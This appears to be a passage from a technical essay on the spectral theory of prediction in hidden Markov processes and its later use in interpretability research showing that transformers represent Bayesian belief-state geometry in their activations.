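If a process depends only on its last R symbols, the index of the zero eigenvalue equals R, and h(L) reaches h exactly at L = R + 1. For example, an observer of the repeating sequence 010101… knows the position in the cycle after one symbol, so the index is 1. Riechers and Crutchfield also describe a family of processes with adjustable order. In one of them, runs of exactly five 1s alternate with runs of at least three 0s. An observer always knows the state after five symbols, so the index is 5.

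When no finite window is enough, the index gives only the length of an initial period in which the observer fully resolves some of the ambiguity. The block process has an index of 2. At p = 1/2 and q = 1/3, the terms from the zero eigenvalue contribute 0.99 of the 1.62 bits of E, all within the first two symbols, and the other 0.63 bits accumulate gradually. The Even Process has no such period because zero is not an eigenvalue of its W.

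The nonzero eigenvalues give the rates of gradual learning, which can differ from the rates at which correlations fade. Correlations depend on the eigenvalues of the original matrix T. W has those eigenvalues too, but, apart from 1, the ones that come only from T have zero weight in the prediction measures, as −1/2 does in the Even Process. The learning rates come from the new eigenvalues that the uncertain beliefs add. In the block process at p = 1/2 and q = 1/3, correlations shrink by a factor of √q ≈ 0.58 per symbol, while the surplus h(L) − h shrinks more slowly, by a factor of about √p ≈ 0.71. Using the correlations to judge how much history a predictor needs would therefore give an underestimate.

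Riechers and Crutchfield also introduce an excess-entropy spectrum, which is to predictability what the power spectrum is to correlation. At any frequency ω other than zero, it equals

ℰ(ω) = Σ [h(L) − h] cos(ωL), with L running from 1 to infinity,

and it approaches E as ω approaches zero. They compute it from the resolvent of W at z = e^(iω). A nonzero eigenvalue can produce a peak near its own angle in the complex plane, and the peak is sharper the closer the eigenvalue is to magnitude one. A zero eigenvalue of index ν contributes only cosines, up to cos(νω). The definition involves some choice, since other functions also yield E in the limit of zero frequency, and Riechers and Crutchfield chose this one partly because it has a clear interpretation.

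### A process that looks like white noise

Riechers and Crutchfield's main test case is a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit showing whether they differ. They call it Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) because the third bit is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, and it was later used to train transformers. Every third bit is determined by the two before it, but any two bits are independent. The power spectrum is therefore flat, as it would be for fair coin flips. The mutual information between pairs of bits is also zero, so it doesn't reveal this structure either.

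The myopic entropy rate does detect the structure, starting at the third symbol. h(1) and h(2) are both 1 bit, but h(3) is 0.918, because three consecutive symbols have a one-in-three chance of being a complete group. The entropy rate is 2/3 of a bit. E is log₂3 + 2/3, or about 2.25 bits. The log₂3 term comes from the position within the group of three, and the 2/3 comes from the single bit that a predictor has to remember at two of the three positions. Since the surpluses are not zero, the excess-entropy spectrum is not flat.

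The MSP uses 31 uncertain beliefs to describe how an observer who knows the rule but not the position searches for the position. The nonzero eigenvalues that govern this search form two sets of three. Within each set, the eigenvalues are 120 degrees apart in the complex plane, which reflects the period of three symbols. Their magnitude is (1/4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63 in one set and (1/2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.79 in the other. Riechers and Crutchfield associate the two magnitudes with "distinct learning tasks".

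Those tasks are ruling out the first wrong position and then ruling out the last. At first there are three possible positions, two of them wrong. Every three symbols, each wrong position predicts a symbol that is actually random, so the prediction has a 1/2 chance of being right. Both wrong positions remain possible with probability 1/4, a factor of (1/4)^(1/3) per symbol. Once only one wrong position is left, it remains possible after each round with probability 1/2, a factor of (1/2)^(1/3) per symbol. Ruling out the last wrong position is slower, so it determines how h(L) approaches h in the long run.

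The example somewhat favors the new spectrum in a comparison of methods. RRXOR has no pairwise structure by design, so every pairwise method must fail, but counting triples of symbols would reveal the pattern. The excess-entropy spectrum also contains no information beyond the values of h(L), which it rearranges by frequency. The analysis of W is the stronger result, since it explains how long the observer takes to find the position and why. A list of values of h(L) would show the two rates only indirectly.

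### Where the exact formulas stop

All of these results assume a correct model. A power spectrum can be estimated from data alone, but W requires the transition probabilities of an HMM. Crutchfield and colleagues say that the analysis reduces to constructing an ε-machine or "reliably estimating" one. If the model is estimated, the formulas give exact values for that model, so any error in it carries over to the results. How well data can determine such a model is a separate problem. *Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior* (2023) uses MSPs to study part of this problem by calculating how fast observations provide information about a model's unknown parameters.

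The number of beliefs is a more basic limit, because it is infinite for most HMMs that are not unifilar and can be infinite even for a finite ε-machine. For example, suppose a two-state model stays in its current state when it emits a 0 and switches when it emits a 1, and the two states emit 0 with different probabilities. Each 0 multiplies the odds between the states by the same factor, so every additional 0 in a run produces a new belief, and no finite run makes the state certain.

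For models that are not unifilar, Jurgens and Crutchfield estimate h from a single long run instead of using a closed form. They generate a sequence from the model, update the belief after each symbol, and average the entropy of the next symbol under each belief. This works because belief updates typically bring different starting beliefs together, so the long-run average doesn't depend on where the observer starts. The estimate has a sampling error, which is larger than it would be with the same number of independent samples because successive beliefs are correlated. An accuracy of one percent takes about 10,000 samples multiplied by the number of steps over which the correlation persists, which usually takes little computing time.

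C is infinite when the ε-machine has uncountably many states. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) measure how quickly it diverges. They divide the space of beliefs into cells of width ε and calculate the entropy of the cell that contains the current belief. As the cells shrink, this entropy grows like d·log(1/ε). They call d the statistical complexity dimension and use it to compare processes for which C is infinite. For a two-state model whose updates don't overlap, d is the entropy rate divided by the average logarithmic rate at which updates shrink the distance between nearby beliefs.

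This calculation needs some care because different beliefs can lead to the same predictions. In one of their examples, the beliefs form a Cantor set, a fractal with dimension 0.63, although the process is a fair coin. Its ε-machine has one state, so C is zero. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe such cases as rare and easy to detect by checking whether different beliefs lead to different predictions.

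Overlap is a more common difficulty. If two different beliefs can lead to the same new belief after different symbols, the observer loses information about the past, and the formula gives only an upper bound on d. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, correct for this by calculating the rate of that loss. If this rate equals the entropy rate, an optimal predictor discards information as fast as it gains it, so its memory need not grow, but if the rate is lower, its memory has to keep growing.

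Grassberger (2024), in *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield*, disputes the novelty of this work, calling the belief-state algorithm for h "supposedly new", and proposes a different complexity measure for cases where C is infinite.

None of this replaces the formulas for E, S and **T**, because *Divergent Predictive States* deals only with the beliefs that an observer keeps returning to, and these measures depend on the uncertain beliefs that come before. For infinite cases, Riechers and Crutchfield hope that future work can use a series of finite ε-machines that approximate the process increasingly closely, with exact values at each stage. They do not show how quickly the values would converge.

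## What the transformer research took from this mathematics

Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai later co-founded Simplex, a research organization that applies the theory of prediction to neural networks. Three parts of the earlier work could carry over. The MSP could predict what the activations inside a trained network look like, processes from the spectral papers could serve as training data, and the spectral formulas could help calculate how a network behaves. The main transformer papers rely mostly on the belief states, and only two use eigenvalues or matrix powers to predict what a network will do.

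Riechers explained the connection when he spoke to Filan in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Developers train language models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the previous ones. Computational mechanics, the branch of physics behind the spectral papers, is a theory of how to predict as well as possible. During his PhD, Riechers studied how an observer's uncertainty about the next symbol falls as more symbols arrive, using what he calls the "spectral structure" of belief updating. As a language model processes more of a text, its uncertainty should fall in the same way. For neural networks, he considers the MSP more important than the ε-machine, partly because it does not require a stationary process.

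Riechers calls the theory a foundation for AI safety rather than a full answer, and hopes it can connect the mechanisms inside a network with the network's behavior. He also thinks it gives a reason to expect very capable models. A fox has to predict a mouse, which is harder than behaving like one. Similarly, a model of human text has to predict people, which he considers a "vastly greater capability" than acting like them. This argument is about what ideal prediction would take, and it doesn't show how close real models come to it.

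### Looking for beliefs in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen, Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from known HMMs, which let them calculate the correct belief after every sequence. The training data contained only the tokens, not the hidden states. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector of activations, the residual stream, which each layer updates. These transformers had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens.

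Shai and colleagues tested this with linear regression. They ran every possible input through the trained network and recorded the residual stream, a. For each input they also computed the correct belief, b, with Bayes' rule. They then looked for one matrix M and one vector c such that b ≈ Ma + c for all inputs. If the fit is good, a fixed linear map is enough to compute the beliefs from the activations.

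Their main example was the Mess3 process, from a 2017 paper by Sarah Marzen and Crutchfield. It has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token of its current state with probability 0.85, and each other token with probability 0.075. A token is therefore only partial evidence of the state, and an observer can reach infinitely many beliefs about it. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. Because there are infinitely many of them, the exact formulas are impractical for Mess3.

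The regression recovered the fractal from the network's final layer. Since a regression with 64 input variables can fit many patterns by chance, Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually over training as the regression error fell. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was about the same as with all the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

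In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai added a comparison with untrained networks, which gave a much worse fit. They also found the Mess3 fractal in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. No finite HMM can generate two of their other processes. One needs a single quantum bit of memory, and the other needs a more general kind of model that no finite quantum system can match. In both cases an ideal observer keeps a short vector and updates it with every token, and the regression recovered those vectors too. These experiments test the belief geometry but do not use the spectral formulas.

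Mess3 can't show, though, whether a transformer keeps track of anything beyond the next-token probabilities. With the probabilities above, the chance that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of A's state, and the same holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore form the same fractal at a smaller scale, and any transformer that predicts well has to produce them.

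### Different beliefs, same next token

RRXOR, which Shai and colleagues took from Part II, is a sharper test because many of its beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Suppose an observer knows the first bit of a new group of three. The second bit is random whether the first was 0 or 1, but if the second is 0, the third will match the first. An observer who remembered only next-token probabilities would merge the beliefs for the two possible first bits and could then only guess the third. A transformer may not need to keep the two beliefs distinct, because it can look back at the earlier tokens.

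The 36 beliefs of RRXOR are points in a four-dimensional space. The regression could not recover them from any single layer, but it could when Shai and colleagues joined the residual streams of all the layers into one vector. The distances between pairs of beliefs in the network's representation matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. For Mess3, both matches were close.

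These two numbers are less independent than they look. The regression is fitted to the true beliefs, so any good fit makes the first number high. The second then mostly reflects how loosely beliefs and next-token predictions are related in RRXOR itself. The main finding is that the linear fit exists. Joining the layers makes a fit easier, since the regression has several times as many inputs, and Shai and colleagues report the held-out and shuffled controls only for Mess3. For RRXOR, they do show that the regression error falls as the transformer's predictions improve, which suggests that the network learns the geometry in training.

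Part of the split across layers makes sense in theory. The final layer only has to produce next-token probabilities, and no later position can read from it, so distinctions that matter only for later tokens are useless there. But the network does not have to drop them, and Riechers told Filan that he would like to understand why it does.

The theory also doesn't require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly, but its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. The linear map is therefore an empirical fact about trained networks.

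The 2024 experiments used the MSP and RRXOR from the spectral papers, with citations to Part I and Part II respectively. They used none of the papers' formulas, nor the eigenvalues of W that set how fast an observer finds its position in RRXOR.

### An attention pattern from an eigenvalue

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct use of spectral ideas. Bayesian updating is sequential because each belief depends on the one before, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel and only its attention heads move information between them. At position d, a head computes a weighted sum of vectors v(s) from every position s up to and including d, with weights A(d, s). The weights are never negative and sum to one, and v(s) does not depend on d.

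Piotrowski and colleagues asked what an observer would believe if each token could only contribute separately. Let b(z) be the observer's belief after starting from π and seeing only the token z. If n more tokens pass unseen, this belief becomes b(z)Tⁿ, so a token n places back changes the starting belief π by b(z)Tⁿ − π.

For Mess3, T has 1 − 2x on its diagonal and x everywhere else, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. Its eigenvalues are 1 and, twice, ζ = 1 − 3x. The entries of b(z) − π add up to zero, so this vector has no part belonging to eigenvalue 1, and every multiplication by T just multiplies it by ζ. Since πT = π,

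b(z)Tⁿ − π = ζⁿ(b(z) − π).

Adding the separate changes to π gives the constrained belief at position d:

r(d) = π + Σ ζ^(d−s) (b(z_s) − π), with s running from 1 to d.

For a head to build this sum, A(d, s)v(s) has to represent ζ^(d−s)(b(z_s) − π) for every earlier position s. Because v(s) does not change with d, the weights must account for all of the dependence on distance:

A(d+m, s) = ζ^m A(d, s) for d > s.

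The weight on a token should therefore shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x with each further position, whatever the tokens are. At x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on Mess3 at x = 0.15, and it behaved this way. Its attention weights decayed at about the predicted rate and hardly depended on the tokens. The vectors v(s) formed three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the true belief geometry and closely matched the constrained beliefs. The next part of the network, which works on each position separately, then transformed this fractal into the true belief geometry, a step for which the theory has no formula.

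The sign of the eigenvalue ζ also affects how many heads the network needs. When x is above 1/3, ζ is negative, so a token's influence should switch direction with every step. One head can't do this, because its attention weights are never negative. At x = 0.5, one-head transformers learned a distorted belief geometry and predicted worse. Two-head transformers learned the expected alternating pattern, and their heads' vectors pointed in opposite directions. In the theory, one head covers even distances and the other covers odd distances. This is good evidence for the theory, because the number of heads needed can be calculated from the data's eigenvalue before training.

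The token embeddings at the first two positions have the opposite sign from the prediction, and Piotrowski and colleagues say they do not know why. The match after attention also gets worse when the probability of emitting a state's own token is outside 0.2 to 0.6. The main text's formula is also wrong because it does not reweight the states by how likely each was to emit the token. At the 2024 settings, it gives A's state a probability of 0.58 after a single A, while Bayes' rule gives 0.85. Both move the belief in the same direction, so the predicted decay is unaffected.

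Piotrowski and colleagues cite *Beyond the Spectral Theorem* for the projection operators in the general version of their formula. They assume that T is diagonalizable, and for Mess3, whose T is symmetric, the ordinary spectral theorem would have been enough. Part I uses T for correlations and W for predictability. Piotrowski and colleagues use T for prediction because attention, on this account, adds up the evidence from each token separately, much as a correlation ignores the symbols in between.

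### Loss curves from powers of W

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) uses W itself. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of its input, without further training. The usual measure of a model's errors is its loss, the average surprise at the next token. The lowest possible average loss at position L is the myopic entropy rate h(L), which a predictor reaches if its probabilities are exactly right. The formula h(L) = δW^(L−1)u therefore predicts a well-trained network's average loss at every position.

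For the Even Process, the predicted loss is 0.918 bits at the first token and 0.874 at the second, as calculated earlier. It falls to 0.792 at the third and approaches the entropy rate. Riechers and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on this process and several others, and the losses converged to the predicted curves over training. The loss stopped falling after five tokens for a process that depends only on its last five symbols, but kept falling exponentially for the Even Process.

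The transformer research cites *Exact Complexity* and both parts of *Spectral Simplicity*, and names "non-normal spectral theory" as the way to calculate h(L). But the formula it gives uses powers of W without separating the eigenvalues. The excess entropy, E, appears in an appendix. The lowest possible total loss over a long sequence of L tokens is about Lh + E, so E is the extra loss from starting without any context.

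A match with the predicted curve shows that training came close to the optimum, but it shows little about what happens inside the network. On one task, Riechers and colleagues found nearly the same curve for a recurrent network, which has no attention heads and so must use a different mechanism.

Their work on mixed data also shows a limitation of the earlier formulas. Real text comes from many sources, and a model has to infer which kind it is reading. The simplest example is a bag of biased coins, where each sequence consists of flips of one coin. With only a few coins in the bag, the surplus h(L) − h eventually falls exponentially. As the number of coins grows, the surplus approaches 1/(2L) nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the transformers' losses followed this slower curve. The sum of 1/(2L) over all L is infinite, so in this limit E is infinite and the Drazin-inverse formula gives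 no finite value. Riechers told Filan that one should expect this kind of slow, power-law decay for language models in general.

### From small HMMs to language models

The main objection is that researchers may learn little about language models from small, known HMMs. Shai and colleagues acknowledge the gap. Their processes had three to five states and two or three tokens, while a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for a regression. A full set of beliefs about realistic data would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it.

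In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues studied one possible form of compression. They ran five independent processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3, and encoded each set of five outputs as a single token. Representing beliefs about every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but representing separate beliefs about each process takes only 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. A larger network with room for all 242 gave similar results. When noise made the separate beliefs inadequate, networks still started with about ten dimensions and added more later in training.

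This makes the dimension problem less serious, at least for data that splits into nearly independent parts. The work does not repeat the harder test from RRXOR, because each belief about a component again corresponds to exactly one next-output distribution. It uses the belief geometry and Mess3, and cites none of the four spectral papers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the factored approach to two interacting agents and describes separate linear representations of their beliefs in transformers.

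In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for these geometries in a real language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson grouped 16,384 features from one layer and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. The search produced 13 candidates.

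A triangle alone is weak evidence, because unrelated features can each cover a different part of it. Levinson tested whether a position in the triangle predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed, near the corners, in the interior or both. One of the five also did well in a test of whether pushing the activations towards a corner changed the model's text to match. Its corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person writing, although the automatic evaluator couldn't reliably recognize the second-person corner.

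For comparison, Levinson grouped features at random, and three of these groups looked triangular enough to test. None passed in the reported results, although according to one caption, one did. Even if none passed, three random groups are too few to show much. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, there would still be a 29% chance that the five groups that passed, out of 16 tested, were all real. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

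Independent checks are also limited. Simplex supported Levinson's project with a scholarship and computing resources. Keenan Pepper's early replication in recurrent networks, which Shai and colleagues cite, came from a hackathon that Simplex co-hosted.

The search in Gemma also tested less of the theory than the experiments on known HMMs did. A triangle in the activations might represent beliefs about three hidden states, but without knowing those states, Levinson could not check whether the model moves between points in the triangle as Bayes' rule requires. W describes these moves, so the spectral formulas cannot be applied until someone identifies them.
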